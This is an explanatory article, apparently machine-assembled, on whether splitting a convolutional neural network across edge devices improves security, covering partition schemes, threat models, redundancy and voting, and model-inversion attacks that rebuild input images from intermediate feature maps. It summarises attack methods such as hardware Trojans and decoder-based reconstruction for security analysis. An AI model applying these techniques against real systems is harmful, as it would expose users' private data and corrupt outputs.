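# Splitting a convolutional neural network across edge devices as a security measure

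## How a CNN is split across devices, and why that is called a defence

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a computer model that turns an image or other grid of data into an answer such as "this is a handwritten 7". Phones, cars and medical devices use CNNs to recognise what their sensors pick up. Many small devices lack the memory to run a whole network, so engineers cut the trained network into parts and give each device one part. Some hardware security researchers have argued that splitting the network also protects the system, because no single device or device maker then has all of it.

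### What a CNN computes

A CNN is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in an array of numbers, applies a fixed operation to it and passes on a new array, called a feature map. For a digit classifier, the first array is the picture, stored as 28 rows of 28 brightness values. The last array holds ten scores, one for each digit, and the digit with the highest score is the answer.

Most of the arithmetic in a CNN happens in convolution layers, which slide small grids of numbers, called filters or kernels, across their input. At each position, the layer multiplies the filter's numbers by the input numbers under them and adds up the products to get one output number. A 5×5 filter fits into a 28×28 picture at 24 positions across and 24 down, so it produces a 24×24 grid of numbers. Each filter's grid is called a channel, and a layer with six filters outputs a feature map of 6×24×24 numbers.

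An activation function usually follows and acts on each number separately. The most common one replaces every negative number with zero. Pooling layers then shrink the map, for example by keeping only the largest number in each 2×2 block. Fully connected layers come near the end of the chain and compute each output number from all of the input numbers.

The numbers inside the filters and the fully connected layers are the network's weights. Tang and Stefanov (2021), in *Low-memory and High-performance CNN Inference on Distributed Systems at the Edge*, write a layer as Y = op(X), where X is the input, Y the output and op the layer's operation. The weights of a convolution layer form an array whose size is the number of output channels × filter height × filter width × number of input channels. Pooling and activation have no weights. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled examples.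 Afterwards they stay fixed, and the network only computes answers for new inputs. This phase is called inference (Guo, 2025, *Distributed DNN Inference at the Edge*). The splits discussed here divide inference, so the devices run a network that has already been trained.

### Why small devices share the work

*Where to Split?* (Masud, Foley and colleagues, 2026) lists MobileNetV2, a CNN designed for phones, at 2.2 million weights and 8.8 megabytes, and the older VGG16 at 138 million weights and 528 megabytes. A microcontroller, the kind of chip that runs a thermostat, has tens to hundreds of kilobytes of working memory. Its permanent storage may have room for the weights, but the feature maps have to fit into working memory while the network runs. *Split CNN Inference on Networked Microcontrollers* (Lu, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single layer can need more working memory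 than the chip has.

Engineers can compress the network, which tends to reduce accuracy. They can send the data to a cloud server, which adds delay and gives a third party the data. Or they can spread the original network over several nearby devices. Lu and colleagues ran MobileNetV2 on up to eight microcontrollers this way. *Large Neural Network Partitionning for Distributed Inference on FPGAs* (Granger, 2024) described two smaller networks, one of them a CNN with 73,000 parameters, on five inexpensive PYNQ-Z2 boards. The reasons for these designs were memory and speed, not keeping information from the devices. A different group of researchers made the security argument.

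### Three ways to cut

In a **layer-wise split**, each device runs one or more whole layers and sends its output to the next device. Many of the security studies use LeNet, a small digit classifier. In *How Secure is Distributed Convolutional Neural Network on IoT Edge Devices?*, Mohammed, Odetola and Hasan (2020) put LeNet's first convolution and pooling layers on one device and divided the rest among others. The table extends that scheme to four devices, using the feature map sizes that *FeSHI* (Odetola, Khalid and colleagues, 2021) gives for the first four layers.

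| Device | Layers it runs | Output of each layer | Values it sends on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | conv1, pool1 | 6×24×24 = 3,456, then 6×12×12 = 864 | 864 |
| 2 | conv2, pool2 | 16×8×8 = 1,024, then 16×4×4 = 256 | 256 |
| 3 | conv3 | a list of roughly 100 numbers | roughly 100 |
| 4 | two fully connected layers | a second short list, then 10 scores | the answer |

Device 2 holds only the weights of conv2's filters. If each of the 16 filters is 5×5 and spans all six incoming channels, the device holds 16×5×5×6 = 2,400 weights. For every image, it receives 864 numbers and sends 256. It doesn't receive the image itself or the final answer. The designer can choose where to cut the network. If pool1 were moved to device 2, the first link would carry 3,456 values per image, four times as many.

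A **within-layer split** divides a single layer across devices, usually by filters. Two devices could share conv1 by taking three filters each. Both would need the whole picture, and each would produce three of the six channels, or 1,728 numbers. The next layer needs all six channels, so the devices have to exchange their halves before continuing. In *ADaPS-FC*, a 2026 paper on dividing CNNs among small computers, Mateu Cuadrat and Egger call splitting by filters output channel division. They contrast it with input channel division, in which each device receives only some of the incoming channels and computes a partial sum for every output number. The partial sums then have to be added together.

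In the microcontroller system of Lu and colleagues, a coordinator works out which input values each worker needs for each layer and sends them. The workers compute with the filters in their own storage and return their results, which the coordinator routes to the workers for the next layer. No worker ever stores all the weights or all the feature map values of a layer, though everything passes through the coordinator. Splitting within layers adds network traffic, so Masud and colleagues consider it impractical on most edge networks and study only layer-wise splits.

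With a **tile split**, each device gets a piece of the picture and a full copy of the network. The pieces must overlap slightly, or the devices must exchange border values, because a filter near the edge of one tile uses values from the neighbouring tile. If four devices each compute a 12×12 quarter of conv1's 24×24 feature maps, each needs a 16×16 patch of the picture, which is more than a quarter of it. Tang and Stefanov note that a tile split saves memory for feature maps but not for weights, since every device stores all the weights.

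Tiling also gets awkward in the later layers. LeNet's map is only 4×4 after pool2, and a fully connected layer needs every value in its input. Practical designs therefore mix methods. Mateu Cuadrat and Egger divide early layers by height or width and consider dividing by channel only where that no longer works. DeepThings, an older system that Tang and Stefanov use as a comparison, tiles the early layers and leaves the rest to a single, more powerful gateway device.

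### "Horizontal" means two opposite things

The terminology in research on these splits can be confusing. A group around Tennessee Technological University, which wrote most of the early attack papers, uses "horizontal collaboration" to describe the relationship between devices, which pass work to each other as equals. In "vertical" collaboration, as Asif, Kazmi and colleagues (2025) explain in *SHEATH*, an edge device sends data up to a central system and gets results back. The group's papers mostly test a layer-wise split of the network.

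At Leiden University, Mehrafrooz, Siyadatzadeh and colleagues (2026) use "vertical" and "horizontal" for the direction of the cut. In *A Security Analysis of CNN Partitioning Strategies for Distributed Inference*, "vertical partitioning" means placing whole layers on each device, and "horizontal partitioning" means dividing layers among devices. A Tennessee Tech result about horizontal collaboration should therefore usually be compared with a Leiden result about vertical partitioning.

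| Paper | Layer-wise split | Within-layer split | Tile split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odetola and colleagues, *FeSHI* | horizontal collaboration | | |
| Asif and colleagues | layer-wise or sequential partitioning | feature-wise partitioning | data-wise partitioning |
| Mehrafrooz and colleagues | vertical partitioning | horizontal partitioning | data partitioning |
| Tang and Stefanov | sequential partitioning; "vertical" if a device's layers need not be consecutive | horizontal partitioning | data partitioning |
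| Masud and colleagues | pipeline parallelism | tensor parallelism | |
| Mateu Cuadrat and Egger | model partitioning | data partitioning | data partitioning |

"Data partitioning" is nearly as treacherous, since it means tiles alone in Leiden and covers channels as well in the last row.

### The supplier of a part and the owner of a device

Many of the security papers assume that the devices are field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user can configure after manufacture by loading a file called the bitstream. A circuit made for one network can run it efficiently on a small chip, but designing that circuit takes time and specialist skill, so a company may hire an outside firm to do it.

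In *FeSHI*, Odetola and colleagues describe a project owner who keeps the first and last layers of a trained network in-house and sends the middle layers to outside designers. Each designer gets the structure and weights of its own layers, plus supplier test data (pairs of input and output feature maps) for checking its circuit's output. The designer returns a bitstream, and the owner joins all the parts into one system. *SoWaF* (2021), another attack paper from the same university, assumes much the same arrangement. In the LeNet example, devices 1 and 4 would run the owner's designs, and devices 2 and 3 would run outside designs.

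A supplier never needs access to the running system. It sees the weights and test data but has no influence after it delivers the file, so it must build any intended harm into the circuit beforehand. This is usually a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change with a trigger that activates under some condition and a payload that then does the damage.

Mohammed and colleagues consider a different attacker, one who owns a device while the network runs. In their neighbourhood network, devices from different vendors pool their computing power, and some may belong to an attacker. This attacker also has the weights of the layers on their device. Unlike the supplier, they receive the live feature maps of every image that passes through and can change what the device does at any time.

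A system can have an untrusted designer but trusted device owners, or the reverse. A factory may own every board in its chain but have bought one of the designs from a firm it knows little about. A community network may run a design that everyone has inspected on strangers' hardware. The literature often fails to distinguish the two cases. Adeyemo, Khalid and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Capsule Network Inference using Horizontal Collaboration*, define horizontal collaboration as spreading a network over several devices, and then take an outside designer as their attacker.

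### The security claim

The claim that splitting is a defence appears early in Odetola, Mohammed and Hasan's *A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures* (2019). They first built a Trojan into a circuit for a complete network. They used 100 test images to find a range of values that one late layer rarely produces, and made that range the trigger. When the trigger fired, the circuit replaced the next picture with a stored one, so the network classified the wrong image.

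One of the two countermeasures they proposed was to divide the layers into groups and contract each group out to a different, unrelated hardware designer. No designer would then know the size of the network's input or output, or be able to run the complete network to see how often its Trojan fires or whether the final answer changes. They argued that inserting a Trojan without this information is ineffective, and they expected the approach to work against other attacks too, because those also rely on full information about the network. They ran no experiment to test this.

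Two later papers repeat this reasoning in order to challenge it, and both present attacks that work from a single part of the network. Mohammed and colleagues note that earlier attacks assume an attacker who knows what kind of input the network takes, has all the weights and the full architecture, and can watch the consequences. None of this holds for one device in a chain, so a distributed CNN "is traditionally considered more secure". In *FeSHI*, Odetola and colleagues compare seven earlier Trojan attacks and find that all seven need the full architecture to estimate how often the trigger will fire. They write that splitting the network renders current attack techniques invalid because no outside party has the full pipeline. Asif and colleagues still list limited exposure of sensitive information among the benefits of sharing a network, since each device has only parts of the data or model.

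Between 2019 and 2025, the argument for splitting as a defence shifted from preventing wrong answers to preventing leaks. A split could help with one and not the other, so it makes sense to assess them separately.

One thing to protect is the input. The picture may be a medical scan or a view of someone's living room, and the owner of device 2 should not be able to recover it from the 864 numbers the device receives. Another is the model, meaning its weights and architecture, which may have been expensive to produce and which a competitor would like to copy. Even a "curious" device, which computes correctly but whose owner tries to extract information from the data it handles, can threaten both.

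The third is the correctness of the answer, which is threatened by a malicious device that deliberately returns wrong results, or a Trojan that does so on a supplier's behalf. The last is availability, whether the service produces an answer at all. Asif and colleagues see an advantage in sharing work among edge devices because the system no longer depends on a cloud connection as its single point of failure. In a plain layer-wise chain, though, device 3 cannot start until device 2 has finished, and if any of the four devices stops, there is no answer.

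## What distribution provides and what it does not

In one line of *FeSHI*, Odetola and colleagues justify treating a split as a defence by saying that a partitioned CNN acts like a distributed network and so has "the inherent security feature of such networks". They don't say which feature they mean. The six works they cite there are about partitioning, and none has security in its title. They spend the rest of the paper attacking a partitioned CNN, so they rely little on the claim.

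Deswarte, Blain and Fabre (1991), in *Intrusion Tolerance in Distributed Computing Systems*, point out that distribution isolates the elements of a system, so an intruder in one machine gets physical access to only a part. But they are describing systems designed so that such an intrusion does no harm. Without that design work, distribution may well make a system less secure. Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, list keeping data local as a benefit of distribution, and a larger attack surface and the risk of spreading failures as drawbacks.

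Four properties could make a distributed system secure: no member knows everything, members fail independently, spare copies exist, and honest members can agree on a result even if others lie. A layer-wise split partly provides the first. Whether the devices fail independently depends on who made them. The split provides no spare copies and no way for honest devices to agree on a result if others lie.

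### Separation of knowledge

In the four-device LeNet chain, device 2 holds 2,400 weights and never receives the picture. Anyone who wants a complete copy of the weights has to take over all four devices. Suppose each device has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, meaning that an attacker controls it or its circuit contains a Trojan. The probability that all four are compromised is then 0.05⁴, or about six in a million. If one device held the whole network, the probability would be 5%, so splitting the network does protect the weights better.

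Distribution protects the picture less than the weights. Device 1 receives the picture directly, so the 5% risk there remains, and devices 2 and 3 receive feature maps computed from it. Splitting conv1's filters between two devices would double the number of devices that receive the picture, and splitting the picture into tiles would remove the protection of the weights.

### A chain has no spare parts

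Any device in the chain can change the answer, because every later layer works from what it sends. The chance that all four devices are good is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%. That leaves an 18.5% chance that at least one device can corrupt the answer, nearly four times the 5% chance with a single device. An attacker in the middle of a chain may find it harder to do subtle damage, as Odetola, Mohammed and Hasan argued in 2019. That would reduce the harm a bad device can do, but not the chance of having one.

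The same arithmetic applies to device failures. In *Guardians of the Deep Fog*, Yousefpour, Devic and colleagues (2019) calculate the probability of any pattern of failures by multiplying r for each device that works and 1 − r for each device that fails, where r is that device's reliability. Their example has four devices with reliabilities of 0.98, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.94. All four work 85.8% of the time, so a plain chain would fail on about one picture in seven.

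In a follow-up experiment reported in *ResiliNet*, Yousefpour, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split the first version of MobileNet across three machines and assumed that the last one, in the cloud, always works. Accuracy was 86.6% with all three running. When either of the first two failed, it fell to about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. They then added links that bypass a failed machine and trained the network with simulated failures. This raised accuracy to 75.6% with the first machine down and 59.2% with the second down, but it was still about 10% with both down. The resilience came from the extra links and the retraining. Their failure model covers only machines that stop, not machines that keep running and send false numbers.

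Within-layer splits can degrade more gently, because losing a device removes only some of the channels, but here too the designer has to add redundancy. *RobustDiCE* (Guo, 2024) ranks filters by importance, spreads the important ones over the devices and can store extra copies of them. For the VGG16 network on four devices, this took 267 megabytes on the fullest device, against 429 megabytes when each device stored a full copy. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) studies accidental hardware faults rather than lost devices, and compares two ways of choosing the partition under injected faults. The fault-aware method keeps more accuracy, but accuracy falls under both as faults become more frequent.

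### Three copies and a vote

The standard remedy is to have several processors compute the same result and take a majority vote. Applied to the LeNet chain, this means three devices for each of the four stages, twelve in all, and a trusted voter after each stage. A stage now goes wrong only if at least two of its three devices are bad:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%

The chance of a bad majority at one or more of the four stages is 1 − (1 − 0.00725)⁴, or about 2.9%. That is a large improvement on 18.5%, at three times the devices. (There are cheaper ways to check a device's work, at some cost in certainty.)

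The extra devices weaken secrecy. Each sees the same feature maps as the device it duplicates, and the chance that at least one of twelve is bad is 46%. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, describes the same dilemma for cryptographic keys: storing copies in several places protects a key from loss but gives thieves more places to find it.

### When devices fall together

All of these figures assume that devices are compromised independently, which may not be true. If all twelve run the same firmware, one flaw may let an attacker into every one. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, write that claims of independent failure are rarely correct even for accidental software faults. In the experiments they cite, separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would predict.

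The table keeps each device's own risk at 5% and changes only how the risks are related.

| How compromises are related | Plain chain: at least one bad device | Triplicated chain: bad majority at some stage | Plain chain: all four devices bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully independent | 18.5% | 2.9% | 0.0006% |
| The three copies of a stage always fall together; different stages are independent | 18.5% | 18.5% | 0.0006% |
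| A flaw common to all devices, with probability 2.5%, accounts for half of each device's risk | 12.1% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| All devices always fall together | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Correlation lowers the chance that a plain chain contains a bad device, because if one vendor makes every device, there is only one vendor to worry about. But as the last column shows, it also removes the separation of the weights, which is the one clear benefit of the split.

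The second row matters most when outside firms design the parts. If a supplier delivers one bitstream for a stage and the owner loads it onto three boards, any Trojan in it is on all three. The boards receive the same feature map, so the Trojans activate together and the voter receives three matching wrong results. The owner has then bought twelve devices with no gain in correctness.

Littlewood and Strigini propose making the copies deliberately different, for instance by commissioning different circuits for the same function from different teams. The copies are still not independent, because they share a specification and an input. In the experiments, though, systems built from diverse versions were on average much more reliable than single versions. Littlewood and Strigini also defend using probabilities to describe deliberate attacks. An attack may be planned, but the owner doesn't know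 when it will come or whether it will succeed, and a probability such as 5% expresses the owner's degree of belief.

### Agreement despite liars

The triplicated chain depends on a voter that everyone can trust and on all three copies of a stage receiving the same input. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) covers the case where the sender may be lying. In it, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants, who can pass messages to one another. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor who tells different people different things. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the commander's.

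Three generals can't reliably agree on an order if one of them is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 says he heard "retreat". Either the commander sent two different orders or Lieutenant 2 is lying, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what he heard, then takes the majority of his three values. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each of the other two still has two true values out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants have the same set of values and so make the same choice.

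Coping with f traitors normally takes at least 3f + 1 generals. But if the generals can sign their messages so that nobody can forge or alter them, the problem is solvable for any number of traitors. Byzantine fault tolerance means protection against members that may behave in any way.

In a replicated CNN, the device that sends a feature map to the copies of the next stage acts as the commander in the Byzantine generals problem. A malicious sender could give each copy a different map, and honest copies would then return different results with no majority among them. An agreement protocol can make the copies use the same map but can't ensure that the map is correct, so the sender's work needs to be replicated too.

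The LeNet chain has four devices, which matches the 3f + 1 needed to tolerate one traitor, but it gets no benefit from this because each device does a different job and their results can't be compared. Signatures wouldn't help, because a signature on device 2's output proves that device 2 sent those 256 numbers but not that it computed them correctly.

### Why a feature map is not a secret share

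Shamir addressed the problem of copied keys by dividing a secret into n pieces so that any k of them recover it and any k − 1 reveal nothing. The method hides the secret in a random polynomial. For an example with k = 2 and n = 3, we do all arithmetic modulo 17, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. To share the secret 5, we pick a random number from 0 to 16, say 3, and form the line q(x) = 5 + 3x. The three pieces are q(1) = 8, q(2) = 11 and q(3) = 14.

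Two pieces determine the line and therefore the secret, q(0) = 5. Someone with only the first piece knows that the line passes through 8 at x = 1. For each possible secret from 0 to 16, exactly one line does that, and all 17 lines are equally likely, so that person learns nothing about the secret, however much computing power they have. With n = 2k − 1 pieces, the owner can lose k − 1 of them and still recover the secret from the rest. The basic scheme assumes that people hand in true pieces, though. If the second holder reported 12 instead of 11, the recovered secret would be 4, and no one could detect the mistake from those two pieces alone.

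A feature map differs from a Shamir piece in two ways. First, it contains no random numbers. The conv1 and pool1 layers apply fixed arithmetic, so the same picture always produces the same 864 values. Second, it must contain at least the information that identifies the digit, because devices 2, 3 and 4 work out the digit from those values alone. A single Shamir piece would be useless to them. The first device also doesn't remove much information by shrinking the data, since it takes in 784 brightness values and sends on 864.

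An intermediate feature map usually contains far more information than the network's final output. *What Your Features Reveal* (2026) reports high-fidelity reconstructions of images from intermediate features, without access to the model's inner workings. Split language models have a similar weakness. In *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) recovered users' prompts from the models' intermediate values, with accuracies above 90% for two of their three attacks.

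Secure multi-party computation is a family of techniques that can run a CNN on values that hide the input. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) aims to protect n parties even if n − 1 of them are malicious, provided that a separate helper doesn't collude with them. Such protection requires a lot of computation and communication. *PrivDFS* (2025) calls it impractical when answers are needed quickly, and describes ordinary split inference as the efficient alternative that leaves the features exposed.

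### Fragmenting with a purpose

One line of research did try to get security from the splitting itself. In *Fragmentation-Redundancy-Scattering*, Deswarte (1991) credits the original principles to Laprie, Powell and Fraga. Deswarte and Powell, in *Intrusion Tolerance and the MAFTIA project*, trace the work to a file system that Fraga and Powell published in 1985. The designer cuts sensitive information into fragments so that no fragment reveals anything significant on its own. Several copies of each fragment then go to different sites, so that the information survives if some copies are destroyed or tampered with. For the parts of the system that decide who may log in or open a file, a majority of sites must be honest, and Deswarte describes the administrators as "untrusted (but non-conspiring)".

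A layer-wise split divides the network and scatters the fragments across devices, but it keeps no copies, and nobody has checked that the fragments are meaningless. Later work on processing fragmented data shows how much checking that takes. *Fragmentation of Confidential Objects for Data Processing Security in Distributed Systems* (Fabre and Pérennou, 1995) allows the designer to break up a confidential item only if some of the pieces are no longer confidential, collecting those pieces does not make the original easy to recover, and those pieces involve enough computation to be worth sending out.

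*An Object-Oriented View of Fragmented Data Processing for Fault and Intrusion Tolerance* (Fabre and Randell, 1992) uses the example of a medical record divided into administrative and medical data. Untrusted servers can process both halves as long as a trusted workstation keeps the links between them. The pieces on the servers never communicate directly, and an intruder there isn't supposed to be able to tell which pieces belong to the same application. To guard against wrong results, the scheme adds copies and relies on a majority of them running correctly.

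Distribution can protect a secret that lies in the link between harmless items, because a trusted machine can withhold that link. A CNN is poorly suited to this approach because every feature map contains content from the picture, and each device in a layer-wise chain sends its map directly to the next.

### Writing the threat model

Whether a split is good enough depends on who might attack it, so the owner needs a threat model, a written statement of what each party can do. The owner can write one in five steps.

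1. List everyone who touches the system, including the supplier of each design, the owner of each device, whoever runs the network links and the users. Mark each as trusted, curious or malicious, and give a board's designer and its owner separate entries.
2. Write down what each party holds: weights, live feature maps, supplier test data. Note who runs the first layers, and so sees the picture, and who runs the last, and so can write any answer they like.
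3. Find out who can submit pictures. A device owner who is also a user can pair pictures of their own choosing with the feature maps that arrive at their device, which is ideal material for learning to reverse the process.
4. Decide who may collude. Two devices under the same administrator, or from the same vendor, should count as one party unless there is a good reason to separate them.
5. For each thing worth protecting, name the smallest group that could break it.

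In the plain LeNet chain, the number of devices an attacker needs depends on the goal. Any one device can spoil the answer or stop the service. Device 1 alone can leak the input image, and perhaps device 2 can too. Only obtaining the full set of weights requires all four devices. Unlike Shamir's secret sharing, the chain has no threshold k below which colluders learn nothing, because each additional device gives them more weights and feature maps.

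In *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration* (2026), the user's device is trusted and the outside servers handle encrypted data without ever receiving the key, so they gain nothing by colluding. This protects the data from curious servers, but the threat model leaves out servers that return wrong results.

The table compares these assumptions with those of the main papers on split CNNs.

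| Source | Possible attacker | What the attacker has | Trusted | Collusion or several attackers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odetola and colleagues, *FeSHI* | Outside designer of middle layers | Structure and weights of its own layers, supplier test data | The project owner, who builds the first and last layers | One attacker |
| Mohammed and colleagues | Owner of a middle device | Weights and live feature maps on that device | First and last devices | One attacker |
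| Asif and colleagues | Malicious device | Weights, inputs and outputs of one layer | Some devices, which may be curious, and all links | One attacker, or several that are not neighbours |
| *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration* | Curious edge and cloud servers | Encrypted data | The user's device | Servers may pool what they see |
| *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* | Up to n − 1 malicious parties, or a curious helper | Its own input and the messages it receives | Links between parties | Malicious parties may cooperate, but not with the helper |

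The early attack papers mostly assume that the devices at both ends of the chain are trustworthy and that there is a single attacker between them. This excludes the two positions where an attacker would have the most power. It also lowers the chance of at least one bad device in the earlier calculation from 18.5% to 9.75%, because only devices 2 and 3 are in doubt. The assumption is reasonable for a company that runs the first and last layers on its own boards, but not for a neighbourhood network that assigns layers to whichever devices are free.

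Later papers relax some of these limits. *Detection and Mitigation of Subtle Feature-map Attacks* (Patel, Hasan and Rahman, 2024) considers one or more untrusted devices. Asif and colleagues call it "naive" to assume that partial access makes a system resilient, and they allow several attackers, but no two in a row. They also assume the links are secure, whereas in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) an attacker may tamper with the features sent from device to server.

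When one firm supplies several parts, the analysis should also consider attackers on neighbouring devices. If devices 2 and 3 work together, they hold every layer from conv2 to conv3. Device 3 can also hide tampering by device 2 by passing on a plausible output regardless of what it receives, so a check on the link between them is useless unless a trusted device carries it out.

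## What one device can reconstruct of the input

The owner of device 2 in the LeNet chain may try to reconstruct the input picture from the 864 numbers the device receives. Researchers call this a reconstruction attack, or model inversion. Its success depends on how much information the earlier layers discard and what the attacker knows about those layers.

### What the layers keep and discard

The conv1 layer turns 784 pixels into 3,456 numbers. Before the activation function, each number is a weighted sum of 25 pixels plus a constant, so someone who knows the filters can write 3,456 linear equations in 784 unknowns. A pixel near the middle of the picture lies under each of the six filters at 25 positions, so it appears in 150 equations, while a corner pixel appears in only six. As long as the filters differ enough, these equations have a single solution, the original picture.

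When the ReLU activation function replaces a negative sum with zero, the attacker loses an equation and learns only that the sum wasn't positive. If half of the sums are negative, 1,728 equations remain, still more than twice the number of pixels. Max pooling then keeps the largest of every four numbers but not its position, so the attacker knows that one of four sums equals the number kept and that the other three are no larger.

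Pool2 outputs only 256 numbers, and many different arrays of 784 pixels would produce exactly the same map. But almost none of those arrays look like a digit, so an attacker who expects a digit can ignore most of them.

Training also affects which details of the input can be recovered. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos et al., 2026) explains that a network only has to do its task, not preserve the image, so it tends to give similar values to different local details. The images that share a feature map form a region, and the attacker can't tell from the map alone which image in that region was the input.

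Fully connected layers discard more, because they lose the layout of the picture, which the feature map of a convolution layer keeps.

Layer outputs shrink less with depth in larger networks. A colour picture of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values. For a picture of this size, the third of the four stages of ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, outputs 200,704 numbers, and the last stage outputs 100,352.

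### Three basic attacks

He, Zhang and Lee (2019) made the first systematic study of this problem in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*. They split a network once, between a trusted device that runs the early layers and an untrusted party that runs the rest. They attacked LeNet on handwritten digits and a CNN with six convolution layers on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. Their three attacks differ in what the attacker has to know.

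An attacker who knows the weights of the early layers can search for the picture directly. They start from a plain grey image, run it through their own copy of those layers and compare the result with the feature map they received. They then adjust every pixel slightly to bring the two maps closer, and repeat this 500 times for a shallow cut or 5,000 times for a deep one. The quantity to minimise is

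‖f₁(x) − v‖² + λ·TV(x)

where x is the candidate image, f₁ the early layers and v the received feature map. The first term is the squared difference between the two maps. The second is an image prior, a preference for pictures that look natural. Here it is the total variation, which adds up how much each pixel differs from its neighbours below and to the right:

TV(x) = Σ √((xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² + (xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ)²)

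The prior favours smooth areas with few edges, and λ sets its weight. Deep cuts need a larger λ because the feature map constrains the image less. In a later version of the work, *Attacking and Protecting Data Privacy in Edge-Cloud Collaborative Inference Systems*, He, Zhang and Lee set λ to zero for LeNet cuts before the first fully connected layer, where the feature map was enough to reconstruct the input without a prior.

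An attacker who doesn't know the weights, but can submit pictures and see the resulting feature maps, can train a decoder, a second network that turns the maps back into pictures. Training minimises the mean squared error between the decoder's output and the true picture. The decoder's architecture needn't resemble the original network's. Once trained, it reconstructs each new picture in a single pass.

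An attacker can train a decoder on images from outside the network's training set, even images of a somewhat different kind. Titcombe, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Defences Against Model Inversion Attacks for Split Neural Networks*, trained a decoder on 5,000 handwritten letters and used it to reconstruct digits. The results were blurrier than those from a decoder trained on digits, but each digit was still recognizable.

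An attacker who lacks the early layers' weights and cannot submit pictures can first build a substitute for those layers. The attacker needs all of the later layers, f₂, and labelled pictures of the right kind. The attacker puts an untrained network g in front of f₂ and trains g until f₂(g(x)) gives the right label for most pictures. The feature maps from g may then be similar to the real ones, in which case the attacker can run the pixel search through g. This attack is limited because a substitute can get the labels right without closely matching the real layers.

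The table gives the results as SSIM, a similarity score where 1 means identical. He and colleagues treated anything below 0.3 as unrecognisable. In the decoder and substitute rows, the attacker has pictures of the same kind as the training data but not the training data itself.

| Attack | Attacker needs | LeNet, after conv1 | LeNet, after conv2 and ReLU | CIFAR10, 1st convolution | CIFAR10, 4th | CIFAR10, 6th |
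| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel search | Early weights | 0.997 | 0.600 | 0.996 | 0.694 | 0.163 |
| Decoder | Pairs of pictures and feature maps | 0.995 | 0.805 | 0.999 | 0.680 | 0.220 |
| Substitute, early architecture known | All later layers, labelled pictures | 0.912 | 0.465 | 0.915 | 0.172 | 0.010 |
| Substitute, early architecture guessed | All later layers, labelled pictures | 0.695 | 0.323 | 0.155 | 0.047 | 0.079 |

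In the running example, device 2 receives the map after pool1, which lies between the two LeNet cuts. An attacker with the early weights or a trained decoder should therefore be able to read the digit easily. For CIFAR10, however, six convolution layers seemed enough to hide a small photograph.

He et al. also tested every LeNet layer and found that reconstruction quality dropped sharply at the first fully connected layer. They used the substitute attack, the weakest of the three, so the drop doesn't show that the layer would stop the two stronger attacks.

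### Stronger image priors and deeper cuts

Total variation is a crude prior, since many smooth pictures don't show anything recognizable. Dong, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy Vulnerability of Split Computing to Data-Free Model Inversion Attacks*, had already set out to "debunk" the privacy claim for splitting. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 go further by using image generators trained on large picture collections, which let an attacker restrict the search to pictures the generator can produce. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, point out that a learned prior helps only to the extent that it matches the private pictures.

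*Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN) that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic face. Earlier GAN attacks searched for a list whose face produced the observed feature map. This attack starts the same way, then divides the generator into blocks and adjusts the values passed between them, one block at a time. This method is called progressive feature optimisation. The early blocks control the overall appearance and the later ones control the details. Limiting how far the values can move keeps the output looking like a face.

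One study attacked ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on 64×64 images of faces, assuming the attacker knew the weights of the early layers. At the deepest of the three points where the network was split, the reconstructions reached a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.697, where 1 means identical to the original. The pixel search of He and colleagues reached 0.310. The study's attack scored 0.537 with a GAN trained on a different face collection, and 0.393 when the attacker didn't have the weights and had to query the network about each candidate image.

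In *DRAG*, Lei, Chen and Chen (2025) used the diffusion model Stable Diffusion, which makes a picture by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the attack estimates the finished picture, runs the estimate through the known early layers and uses the difference between their output and the received feature map to steer the next step. They attacked three large vision networks with public weights. Two were vision transformers, which process a picture as a list of patches, and the third, CLIP-RN50, was a CNN.

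DRAG's reconstructions from the last of the CNN's five blocks scored 0.90 for similarity of content, against 0.67 for the pixel search. This score compares the pictures' features in another network, DINO, and 1 means a perfect match. At the first block, an older method scored better than DRAG, since a shallow feature map can be inverted with little help from a prior. The test used only 30 pictures. Here too, the results depended on how well the prior matched the target. When Lei and colleagues used a diffusion model trained only on bedrooms, the content score at the last layer of one of the transformers fell from 0.93 to 0.72.

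FIA-Flow, the attack in *What Your Features Reveal*, is a two-stage decoder trained on 4,096 pairs of pictures and feature maps. The first stage converts the feature map into the compressed form that Stable Diffusion uses for pictures. The second corrects the result once, moving it towards the compressed form of a real picture, and a standard decoder then turns it into an image.

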